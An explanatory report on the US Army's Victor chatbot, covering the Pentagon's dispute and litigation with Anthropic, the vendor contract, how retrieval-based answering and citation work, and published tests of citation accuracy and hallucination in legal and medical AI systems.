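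Army offices had been building chatbots and training models since 2023, so Victor was less rare than Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) suggested in calling it a rare case of the military building AI tools for itself. Semafor also mentioned the Pentagon's feud with the AI company Anthropic, but not as a reason for Victor. The Army's earlier projects show it wanted its own tools well before that feud began.

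### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had also planned to offer Anthropic's model, Claude, on GenAI.mil. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and for a time it was the only AI model approved for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out during talks over the site. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

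In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

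Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove Claude.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military makes military decisions and that it could choose another supplier. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might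 one day be critical to national defense. But he argued that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using it this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to help improve reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Hegseth saw the two bans as a company's attempt to gain a veto over military operations. The Pentagon said the country already had strong laws on surveillance, DefenseScoop reported. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected that the company kept offering exceptions for particular weapons when he could not predict everything the military might use AI for in the next 20 years, according to SecurityWeek. The AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a company inside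 military systems should not keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

Michael also feared depending on one supplier. Fortune reported that he recalled imagining a guardrail or a refusal stopping the software during a fight and leaving people at risk. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might cut the military off. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms.

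Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it in public. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what military users typed, although the Pentagon had warned of hidden access to Claude. The two bans existed only in the contract, and to change Claude's behavior, Anthropic had to train a new version, which the Pentagon could test before using it.

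A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, under a law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the best account of the reasoning. Anthropic told the judges that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic would shape each one through training. It also held that the company's motives made no difference under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering sabotage and deception, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

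The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion was still in force as December approached. Anthropic's victory in California does not lift it, because that case concerned the other law.

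Victor answers questions from manuals and unit reports, which involves neither of the uses that Anthropic banned. The dispute is still relevant because Victor also has a supplier, and officials and judges had to work out how much power a supplier keeps after delivering a model.

### What the Army would own

WIRED reported in April 2026 that the Army provides Victor's data and manages the platform, while an outside company that the Army did not name runs and fine-tunes the models. Victor is the Army's own chatbot in the sense that the Army controls what goes into the system and how soldiers use it. With a fully commercial service such as ChatGPT Mil, the supplier also designs the product and decides when to add features.

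Control of the data is the best reason to build. The Army can decide which reports Victor includes, mark unchecked ones and remove a manual when a new edition appears. It could also keep the forum's discussions if it changed suppliers. But running a platform doesn't guarantee that the material survives, as NIPRGPT's users found.

Building a model may be no better than buying one for keeping the Army's data from the supplier. The Pentagon used Claude without letting Anthropic see the questions. Fine-tuning makes this harder because whoever trains the model needs training data. If Victor's vendor trains it on unit reports, the vendor could see more of the Army's sensitive text than a commercial supplier whose model only looks up passages. The Army could reduce the risk by requiring the vendor to do all the work inside military systems.

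GenAI.mil has the advantage of offering three suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them. If one withdraws or quarrels with the Pentagon, users can switch to another the same day. An official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock," in which leaving a supplier becomes too difficult or expensive.

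How hard it would be to leave Victor's vendor depends on how the system works. Another company's model could search the same documents, but it would lack the vendor's fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model is open and the contract gives the Army a copy, the Army can keep using it without the vendor. If the model is closed, the next supplier would have to repeat the training. That may not be a major obstacle, at least for a model as small and quick to train as TRACLM.

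The appeals court's concern about new versions of Claude also applies to Victor, because its vendor can change how the chatbot behaves each time it trains the model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings its users cannot inspect. Whether the Army builds a model or buys one, it has to test each version before soldiers rely on it.

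GenAI.mil is probably cheaper, at least at first. Army users can use the site for free, so a doctrine assistant there would mostly take staff time. Victor needs its own vendor and platform, and its forum will need people to look after it, as the captains who ran CompanyCommand found. Heavy use could change that, because a large model needs more computing power per answer than a small one.

Commercial models also improve quickly, though soldiers have to wait for them. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost nine months after the site opened and nearly two months after OpenAI's target. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. A fine-tuned model involves the same wait and an extra step, since the vendor must repeat the training whenever it moves to a better starting model. The vendor could skip that step by relying on retrieval alone.

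### Whether the Army will end up hiring a large AI company

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told WIRED that the Army might later hire a large AI company because they build better models. The Pentagon's recent history supports this view, since commercial services have replaced both NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. Mazol dismissed the department's earlier tools as "homebrew, bespoke models" and said frontier models had replaced them. GPT-5 also outperformed the Korean researchers' fine-tuned model.

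The Army can counter that a better model will not fix its main problem. If a useful report never reached the archive, or nobody marked an old manual as out of date, even the best model will have to rely on the same flawed material. For a simple question, such as what a manual requires before a unit moves its command post, finding the right passage is most of the task. A modest model can probably put that passage into plain English.

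A small model would also be cheaper to run. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same September conference as Mazol that the department did not have enough computing capacity to put AI in everything. He wanted models sized for each job. Answering doctrine questions from large numbers of soldiers is a good candidate for a smaller model.

This reply is convincing for simple questions but less convincing for the harder ones that make a lessons archive valuable. Two units may report opposite results with the same equipment, or the closest report may describe a different kind of terrain. The model then has to detect and explain the difference, and sometimes report that the collection contains no answer. Stronger models are probably better at this. The Army could test this by giving several models the same documents and questions and having experienced soldiers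 grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

An outside company already runs Victor's models, so if a large company's model won, the Army could switch suppliers and keep the documents and the forum. The new supplier would have to accept Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, even for a chatbot that answers questions about manuals.

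## The prototype shown in April 2026 and how it answers a question

Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, showed WIRED a prototype of Victor for *The US Army Is Building Its Own Chatbot for Combat*, published on April 8, 2026. The platform combined a Reddit-like forum with a chatbot called VictorBot. Soldiers could post questions and observations on the forum, and others could reply from experience. VictorBot answered a soldier's question and cited the posts it used so that the soldier could check them.

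Miller's example was a soldier configuring electromagnetic warfare systems for a mission. "Electromagnetic warfare is such a hard topic," Miller told WIRED, adding that Victor "can generate a response and cite all of the lessons learned" from different units. (IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* repeats these remarks but contains several errors elsewhere.) "All" is an overstatement, because a system of this kind normally gives its language model only a selection of what it finds, and a lesson left out of that selection will not appear in the answer or its citations.

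Lt. Col. Nielsen told WIRED that different brigades, each with several thousand soldiers, kept making the same mistakes because knowledge stayed inside the unit that had learned it. GAO's auditors had found a similar problem in the 1990s, but they also found that mistakes continued after the Army had distributed the lessons widely. VictorBot might do better than a handbook because a soldier can ask about a particular problem when it comes up, but it can't make a commander act on the answer.

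If VictorBot finds nothing useful, the soldier can ask on the forum, and VictorBot could use a good reply there to answer the next soldier who asks. This only works if people keep posting. A soldier who gets a quick answer from the chatbot has less reason to start a discussion, so over time VictorBot could be left with older and older posts.

Nielsen also told WIRED that Victor would be "one of the only sources with access to authoritative Army information." That is doubtful for doctrine, since much of it is on the open web. Victor's advantage is its access to unit reports and the forum, but most of that material is not authoritative in the Army's sense; a forum post, for example, is one soldier's opinion until somebody validates it.

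Miller said the system drew on more than 500 data repositories, which included lessons from the war in Ukraine and from Operation Epic Fury, the U.S. air campaign against Iran. The number is hard to interpret, since a repository can be a huge database or a folder with a dozen reports. It may also include sources that the Army had identified but not fully loaded, because officials said in August that they were only starting to load a list that had grown to over 1,600 databases. The campaign against Iran was less than six weeks old when the article appeared, which left little time to validate the material on it.

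### The vendor, and mistakes in later reports

Miller would not name the outside vendor that runs Victor's models, on the grounds that the contract was not yet public, but the Pentagon had announced a contract for Victor two months earlier. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2026), a copy of the Pentagon's regular list, includes a January 30 award to Torch Research LLC, a small business in Leawood, Kansas, for the "Victor Software as a Solution Program" at Fort Leavenworth. The contract is worth up to $43.9 million. HigherGov (2026), which tracks government contracts, gives the company's name as Torch.AI and the official description as "Combined Arms Command (CAC) Victor", so this is clearly the same Victor.

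Miller probably meant Torch, but this is an inference. Miller may have been referring to a different contract, perhaps one for the models alone, with Torch supplying the platform around them. The contract record listed no subcontractors in February, though Torch could have hired one later.

The contract terms help show how far Victor is the Army's own. It is officially described as software as a service, which usually means that the supplier runs the software and the customer pays to use it. The Army committed $12 million for the first year, which ends on January 29, 2027, and can extend the contract to 2031. Any company could bid, but only one did, so the Army had no rival offer to compare its price with.

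IBTimes UK said the Army would build and control Victor "entirely in-house", but reported in the next paragraph that an outside vendor would run the models. It also called the data classified, which WIRED did not. Semafor described the material as "internal information", which need not be classified, and CSET's *The US Army Is Building Its Own Chatbot for Combat* (2026), a notice from the Georgetown center where Lauren Kahn works, called it "real military data".

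The Army's later plans also make classified data unlikely, at least in the first version. The Army describes Victor as a mobile-first application, and officials expect soldiers to use it on their cellphones, but classified reports generally have to stay on separate networks and approved devices. The Army could build a second version for those networks, as it did with CamoGPT.

The Army had AI chatbots before VictorBot, although IBTimes UK called VictorBot the first in a headline. CamoGPT was in use two years earlier. The earliest predecessor is Sgt. Star, which the Army put on its recruiting website in 2006 (Dietz, 2026, *AI-Powered Chatbot Helps Streamline Recruiting*). The Army has since revived the character as Staff Sgt. Star, an AI chatbot that helps recruiters find regulations and policies without searching through manuals or calling a help desk.

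The Army had tried applying generative AI to lessons from units before Victor. By mid-2025 the Center for Army Lessons Learned was using it in its Quick-Fire dashboard. The Center had moved Quick-Fire from ordinary shared files to Army Vantage, a data platform, and the dashboard also drew on the Center's entire archive of publications, according to the U.S. Army's *Transforming Lessons Learned*. Victor adds a forum and a chatbot on a soldier's phone.

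### Why electromagnetic warfare was the example

Electromagnetic warfare means using, attacking and protecting radio and other signals in combat. A team might listen for enemy radios to locate them, jam the link between a drone and its pilot, or help its own headquarters transmit less so the enemy cannot find it.

Even for a simple jamming task, the team has to decide where to put the jammer, which antenna to use and where to point it, which frequencies to cover, how much power to use and when to switch it on. It also has to coordinate with other units, because a jammer can block friendly radios, including those of a neighboring company, as easily as enemy ones. Commanders therefore keep lists of frequencies that their own side must not jam.

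A setup that worked in one place may fail in another. A jammer has to deliver enough power to the enemy's receiver to drown out the intended signal. In open space, doubling the distance between the jammer and the receiver cuts the received power to a quarter. Hills and buildings can block the jamming signal, and trees weaken it. In a city, thousands of phones and wireless routers make it harder to pick out an enemy transmitter.

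The enemy's equipment matters as much as the terrain. A jammer that covers only a few frequencies has little effect on radios that jump rapidly among many. A jammer also transmits a strong signal, so an enemy with good direction-finding equipment can locate and shell it. In Ukraine, both sides kept changing their drones' frequencies to get around jamming, then began to control some drones through long fiber-optic cables, which radio jammers can't disrupt. Good advice about jamming could therefore be useless by the next season.

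Few soldiers know electromagnetic warfare well. The Army cut most of its force in the field after the Cold War, and in Iraq it had to borrow Navy specialists to help with the jammers that protected vehicles from roadside bombs. It created a career field for its own specialists in 2009 and moved them into its cyber branch in 2018. Practice is also difficult because jamming in the United States can disturb civilian phones, navigation and aircraft.

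It is a good example for Miller's purpose because the knowledge is scattered across units and quickly goes out of date, and a company commander may have no specialist to ask. Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* also uses these systems as its example of the technical instructions VictorBot can give alongside general tactical guidance.

It is also a hard test, because a soldier who needs the chatbot's help with a jammer probably can't tell when its answer is wrong. And the military classifies many details of its equipment and of enemy signals, so an unclassified VictorBot could explain how another unit organized its jamming but might have to leave out the numbers needed to repeat it. Miller's demonstration shows that the prototype could answer a question of this kind, but one example chosen by the project's own side can't show how often such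 answers are right.

### From a question to an answer

The Army has not said publicly how VictorBot finds its material. Chatbots that cite sources usually use retrieval.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole manual covers too many subjects to match any one question well. It stores each passage with its title, date and source. Neighboring passages often overlap so that a sentence near the boundary keeps some of its context.

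Splitting a report into passages can make its lessons misleading by separating them from their headings. If an after-action report lists twelve items under "Mistakes we made" and the software cuts the list in half, the last six items land in a new passage without the heading. One of them might be "placed all antennas beside the command post", and nothing in the new passage would show that this was a mistake. Good software repeats the heading at the top of each passage, but units format their reports differently, and some reports have no headings.

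Next, a program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The list usually has several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Developers train the model on many texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, until related texts get vectors that point in similar directions. A passage about "hiding a headquarters" should then get a vector similar to that of a passage about "concealing a command post", although the main words differ.

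Embedding-based search could help with a problem GAO's auditors had in 2014, when a search for "OCS" returned results on both operational contract support and officer candidate school. If a soldier asked a full question about contractors, the surrounding words would shift the abbreviation's vector toward the right subject. Army jargon remains a weakness, because an embedding model may represent an acronym poorly if it rarely appeared in the training data.

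When a soldier asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The system then compares it with the vectors of the passages, commonly by cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, each with n numbers, the formula is:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and ‖p‖ is the length of p. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

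For example, if q is (2, 1) and p is (1, 2), the top of the fraction is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Each vector has a length of √5, so the bottom is 5 and the similarity is 0.8. Doubling p to (2, 4) doubles both the top and the bottom, so the similarity, which depends only on the vectors' directions, is still 0.8.

Similarity measures how closely two texts are related in subject and wording. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the passage has an 80 percent chance of being right, or even of answering the question. Advice to move a jammer after every use and advice never to move it can have very similar vectors, since both are about moving jammers. An old manual can score as high as the edition that replaced it.

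The comparison is practical at the Army's scale. Ten million passages with 1,000 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up 40 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. Most systems save time by using an index to find the nearest vectors without comparing every one, though this occasionally misses a match. Many also run an ordinary keyword search, because a soldier who types the exact name of a radio wants passages that contain that name. A second model may then improve the order of the best candidates.

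The system gives the language model the question and the top few passages. It usually adds instructions to answer only from these passages, cite the number of the passage that supports each statement, and indicate when the passages contain no answer. The software then turns the cited numbers into links.

The model also generates those numbers, so it can cite a real source for a statement that the source doesn't support. Tests of other systems have found such errors even when every link works. A soldier can rely on a citation only as a place to check the statement.

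Some newer systems let the model run the search itself. The model can break a question into parts, try different search terms, check the first results and search again. This takes longer and uses more computing power, but it can find a passage that a single search would rank too low. The Army has not announced whether VictorBot works this way.

### When the newest lesson ranks third

Suppose a supply officer asks how to use jammers to protect trucks from small drones on forest roads. In this invented case, the search returns three relevant passages, and the system passes only the best two to the model.

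The top result, with a similarity of 0.82, is a four-year-old manual paragraph on protecting convoys with jammers. The second (0.79) is a two-year-old exercise report from a unit that found that trees weakened its jammers and recommended testing them before setting out. The third (0.77) is a month-old note from a unit overseas whose soldiers had found thin cables lying across the road. The drones there were controlled through fiber-optic lines, so jammers did not stop them, and the unit hung nets over the road instead. The note ranks last because most of it is about cables and nets, while the question is about jammers.

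The model therefore writes an answer from the manual and the exercise report. It recommends jammers, tells the officer to test them among the trees, and links to both sources, each of which supports the answer. But the answer leaves out the one lesson that might have changed the plan, and the officer can't tell from the screen that this lesson exists.

Developers could make newer passages rank higher. One simple rule adds a bonus that starts at 0.1 for a passage written today and halves with each year of age:

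| Passage | Similarity | Age | Bonus | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual on convoys and jammers | 0.82 | 4 years | 0.006 | 0.826 |
| Exercise report on trees | 0.79 | 2 years | 0.025 | 0.815 |
| Note on fiber-optic drones | 0.77 | 1 month | 0.094 | 0.864 |

The note now comes first and the manual second, so the model receives the warning. It no longer receives the exercise report, but that matters less than missing the warning.

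But the same rule would help a careless forum post from yesterday just as much. The post could rank above a four-year-old manual paragraph that matched the question better by as much as 0.09. New observations are also the least likely to have been validated by the Army. The system would have to consider both age and validation, and somebody at Combined Arms Command would have to decide how much weight to give a new report from one unit relative to approved doctrine.

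Passing three passages to the model would have solved the problem here, and real systems usually pass more than two. The better current models can take in hundreds of pages. But a longer list takes more computation, and a popular subject will still need a cutoff, with perhaps forty notes for twenty places. The interface could at least show the titles and dates of passages that just missed the cutoff, so the officer would see a recent note on fiber-optic drones and could open it.

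Army officials plan to tailor the results in another way. Paul Reese told a conference in August that soldiers would set up profiles on their phones, so that someone in Alaska or in a jungle would receive the drone tactics relevant to that place. When the soldier moved to another theater, the profile would change and so would the material, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). (AFCEA is a professional association for military communications and the publisher of SIGNAL Media.)

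A profile like this would help with advice that depends on terrain or weather. Every passage would need a reliable label for place and conditions, and in 2014 the military's lessons database had no usable label even for contract support. The filter must also be loose, because showing a soldier in Alaska only lessons from cold places could hide the note on fiber-optic drones until those drones appeared in Alaska.

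### "Trained on" and "retrieved from"

Semafor reported that Victor's model was trained on internal information from Ukraine and Iran. Homeland Security Today wrote that the system "pulls from" more than 500 repositories. These phrases describe different processes, and the difference matters to soldiers who rely on the answers.

A model fine-tuned on a report may later repeat the report's lesson, mix it up with another or fail to produce it. The model has no stored copy of the report, so it can't reliably cite it. A retrieval system gives the model the report's text.

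If a report turns out to be wrong, an administrator can delete it from a retrieval system's collection, but a model trained on the report may keep repeating the mistake until developers train a new version. A retrieval system can also check whether a soldier has permission to see a document before passing it to the model. A fine-tuned model is the same for every user, so if some of its training material was sensitive, a persistent user might get pieces of it out.

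Miller described VictorBot citing lessons, which suggests that its answers come mainly from retrieval. The vendor also fine-tunes the models, so "trained on" may be partly right, but WIRED did not report which texts the vendor uses. They could be field manuals, invented questions and answers like those TRACLM's researchers generated, or the unit reports themselves. Fine-tuning on the unit reports would be the riskiest choice, and retrieval makes it largely unnecessary.

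Fine-tuning could still improve a system that relies on retrieval, without requiring the model to memorize what happened in Ukraine. The vendor could teach the model Army vocabulary, so that it does not repeat Zephyr's mistake of explaining Class V supplies as repair parts. It could train the model to cite passages in a fixed format, to point out when two reports disagree, or to decline to answer when the passages are irrelevant. It could also improve the search by fine-tuning the embedding model on soldiers' questions paired with the passages that answered them.

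The Army could test how much its model has memorized by choosing a lesson that appears in only one report, removing that report from the collection and asking the question again. If VictorBot still gives the lesson, the model has memorized it, and deleting documents will not be enough to correct or protect that lesson. The test takes almost no work, and the Army could repeat it with each new version from the vendor.

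### What the Army has confirmed

Officials have confirmed what material Victor uses and what kind of answers it gives, but very little about how it produces them. In August, Reese said the material includes after action reviews, professional papers, doctrine and the outlines of Army courses, according to AFCEA. The U.S. Army promises "synthesized answers", meaning that each answer combines several sources. The prototype that Miller described to WIRED included citations.

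VictorBot must rank its search results in some way, because Nielsen said in August that soldiers would receive "only the most relevant resources." The idea that it splits documents, turns the passages into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity is an inference from how other systems work. The inference is reasonable because this is the standard approach, but a keyword search followed by a good language model would also fit the Army's statements, as would a model that runs several searches of its own. It is also unknown how many passages VictorBot gives its model, although the fiber-optic drone example suggests that a lot can depend on the number.

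It is unclear whether Victor searches documents in their original systems or keeps its own copies. The U.S. Army says that Victor will connect existing systems, not replace them, while Reese spoke of "ingesting" databases, which normally means copying their contents. Searching each system directly would give Victor the current version of a document, but every system would need to be working and have a decent search function. Copying the documents would give Victor a single collection that it could search quickly, but the copies could become outdated. If the doctrine office withdrew a manual, for example, a person or program would also have to remove Victor's copy.

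### Images and video

Nielsen told WIRED that soldiers would eventually be able to upload images and video to Victor. This could help soldiers who are new to the equipment, because they could photograph an antenna or a damaged vehicle part without having to know its name.

Miller had described a related project in August 2025. The Army was training a model on about 1,000 hours of video of its engineers and mechanics repairing the infantry squad vehicle, a light truck based on the Chevrolet Colorado. Defense One (2025) reported that Miller wanted soldiers to wear smart glasses that would help them diagnose faults and guide them through repairs. "Training" seems to be the right word here, since the videos were meant to teach the model what a repair looks like.

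Victor could handle pictures with much the same retrieval procedure. A model could describe a photograph in words and search with the description. Alternatively, an embedding model could represent pictures and text as vectors in the same space, so that the vector for a photograph of an antenna is close to the vector for the manual's paragraph about that antenna. For video, the software could extract individual frames and transcribe speech.

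Truck repair is an easier subject than electromagnetic warfare, because a truck is the same everywhere and a mechanic can see whether the repair worked. A photograph of a jammer may show a loose cable, but it doesn't show the hill that blocks the signal or the frequencies the enemy is using, so the soldier would still have to supply that information. A photograph of a command post on the forum could also unintentionally reveal a unit's position, equipment and mistakes to everyone with an account, whereas the Army's rules for published lessons protect the identity of the units involved.

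## Whether cited sources make the answers reliable

Alex Miller presented citations as a way to reduce VictorBot's errors, according to NDTV's *US Army Tests AI Chatbot To Guide Soldiers On Battlefield Decisions*. The model may make fewer mistakes because it has the text of a report to work from, and a soldier who opens the link may catch any that remain.

Two evaluations cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) offer some evidence that retrieving sources makes AI answers to legal questions more reliable. In one, commercial legal tools that retrieve sources before answering hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions, although some of their makers advertised them as free of hallucinations. In the other, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58 percent of the time. The evaluations used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that retrieval prevents many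 errors and leaves many others.

### Four ways a cited answer can fail

Suppose a lieutenant in Alaska asks VictorBot how long a small drone can fly in extreme cold. Another unit has tested this and written a report.

The search may miss the report, perhaps because the unit wrote "power packs" instead of the usual "batteries". The model then answers from the drone's general manual and gives a working link to it.

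The model can also misstate a report that the search finds. For example, a unit might write that a drone's flight time fell by 40 percent, and the answer might say it fell to 40 percent. If the drone normally flies for 30 minutes, its actual flight time would be 18 minutes, but the answer would imply 12.

The citation can also be wrong. The model may give the crew correct advice to warm the batteries before takeoff but link to a report on battery storage that doesn't cover warming them, so the lieutenant can't use the citation to confirm the advice.

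Finally, an answer can match its source but be unreliable because the source is wrong, outdated or true only of another theater. A cited report may describe a battery that the Army has since replaced, or an exercise in Poland at −5°C when the soldier asking is in Alaska at −35°C. Comanse warned soldiers about a similar problem, that AI can present a pattern as truth "for a different set of circumstances."

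Citations can help a soldier catch a misread report or a wrong link, but only if the soldier opens the link and compares the report with the answer. They don't reveal reports that the search missed. A soldier can recognize an outdated report only by seeing its date and knowing what has changed since.

Errors at different steps compound. If the search finds the right passage for 90 percent of questions and the model reads that passage correctly 95 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 questions, the search fails on 100 and the model misreads the passage on another 45. At best, 85.5 percent of answers are correct, leaving aside lucky guesses. If one in ten of the passages is also outdated or describes the wrong conditions, the share falls to about 77 percent.

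With these numbers and sound sources, a model that never misread anything would raise the total from 85.5 to 90 percent, while a search that never missed anything would raise it to 95 percent.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers grade citations by precision and recall. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) defines citation precision as the share of citations that at least partly support the statements they are attached to, and citation recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support.

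For example, an answer might contain ten statements, eight of them with one citation each. If six of those citations fully support their statements, precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 percent. The two uncited statements lower recall but do not affect precision.

A developer who reported only precision could improve the score by having the model cite less. An answer with ten statements and a single, correct citation has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 10 percent, but a soldier could check only one of the ten statements against a cited source.

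Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. A sentence that repeats a withdrawn manual counts as fully supported, while a true sentence with no citation counts against recall. Support and truth also diverged in *ReportBench* (2025), which tested two AI agents that write long research reports, one from OpenAI and one from Google. About 79 percent of the OpenAI agent's cited statements matched their sources, but 96 percent of its uncited statements were true. For Google's agent, the figures were 73 and 92 percent.

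The researchers checked the cited statements against their sources and the uncited ones against the web, so the comparison doesn't show that citing a source makes a statement worse. The agents probably left common knowledge uncited and cited sources for specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. But those are the claims a soldier would most want to check.

Public AI search engines did worse that summer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measured citation accuracy of 40 to 68 percent across three of them. Both tests are more than a year old, and current models are much stronger, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

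Anyone testing VictorBot should also ask each question several times, because the same question can bring up different sources on different runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticizes earlier work on citation quality for treating each result as a reliable measurement of the system.

### Tests in law and medicine

Law is a useful comparison for Army doctrine because both have authoritative texts with exceptions and successive versions, and in both a confident mistake can do real harm. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer using retrieved passages. They used 317 questions, some in English about the European Union's data protection law and others in French about a national civil code. Each system paired one of four language models with either keyword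 search or a search that compares vectors.

The researchers split every answer into individual claims and counted a claim as faulty if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one faulty claim.

| Model | Data protection, keyword search | Data protection, vector search | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
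| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |

The choice of model made a large difference. On the civil code with keyword search, moving from the small Llama model to GPT-5 cut the share of faulty answers from 46 percent to 8 percent. The search method also mattered, but which one worked better depended on the model. GPT-5 did better with keyword search on both sets of questions, while GPT-4 did better with vector search on both. The Army would therefore have to test each model and search method together.

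Long answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on data protection. Only 1.5 percent of those claims were faulty, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one. That is close to the roughly 24 percent (1 − 0.985¹⁸) expected if each of 18 claims independently had a 1.5 percent chance of being faulty. An answer from VictorBot that combines several reports would have the same problem.

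It is harder to tell how many of the faulty claims were false rather than merely unsupported. Das and colleagues also published a stricter rate that should count only contradicted claims, but on the civil code it is higher than the ordinary rate for several systems. That could not happen if both rates were calculated from the same set of claims.

Questions written from the viewpoint of legal experts generally led to fewer faulty answers than questions from ordinary citizens or officials. If the same is true of military questions, VictorBot will make more mistakes for the soldiers who know least about a subject.

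Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, somebody cited a real legal authority for a point that it did not support. The tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate, since it leaves out correct filings and mistakes that nobody noticed. But it does show that citing real sources for claims they don't support is a common problem outside the laboratory, and a reader who only checks that the source exists will miss it.

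*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that checks medical answers by splitting them into statements and comparing each one with the page it cites. In a test of GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the test is more useful for judging the method than for judging current models. In an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the program's verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. The Army could use a similar program to check VictorBot, but about one in eight of its verdicts might be disputed.

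Published tests of military language models are less helpful here. Park and colleagues, for example, tested their model's defense knowledge and how well it answered questions, but not whether its citations were accurate. The Army does not appear to have published any accuracy test of VictorBot. *Army Combined Arms Command Launches VICTOR AI Knowledge Platform* (Camden, 2026) describes the August launch as a way to connect soldiers with doctrine and lessons learned, but gives no error rate.

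### Old manuals and new posts

The legal tests provide little evidence about outdated sources, which may be the most serious problem for an archive of lessons. Only three of the 317 questions that Das and colleagues used depended on a particular date or jurisdiction, so a system could get all three wrong and barely change its score.

The results on questions with false premises are more relevant. A good answer to these questions has to correct a mistaken assumption, and error rates on them were high in a separate set of questions that legal experts wrote. A soldier might similarly ask how to carry out a procedure that the Army dropped last year. If the search returns the old manual, a model that follows it will explain the dropped procedure with an accurate citation.

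*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real legal source can still be the wrong one to cite, because it may not apply to the relevant date, jurisdiction or court. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a similar argument about health advice. A source list often shows only that the sources exist, and readers also need to know whether a source supports the specific claim and suits their situation. Whether a source suits a soldier using Victor would depend on the edition of the manual, the theater, the equipment and whether anyone has validated the report.

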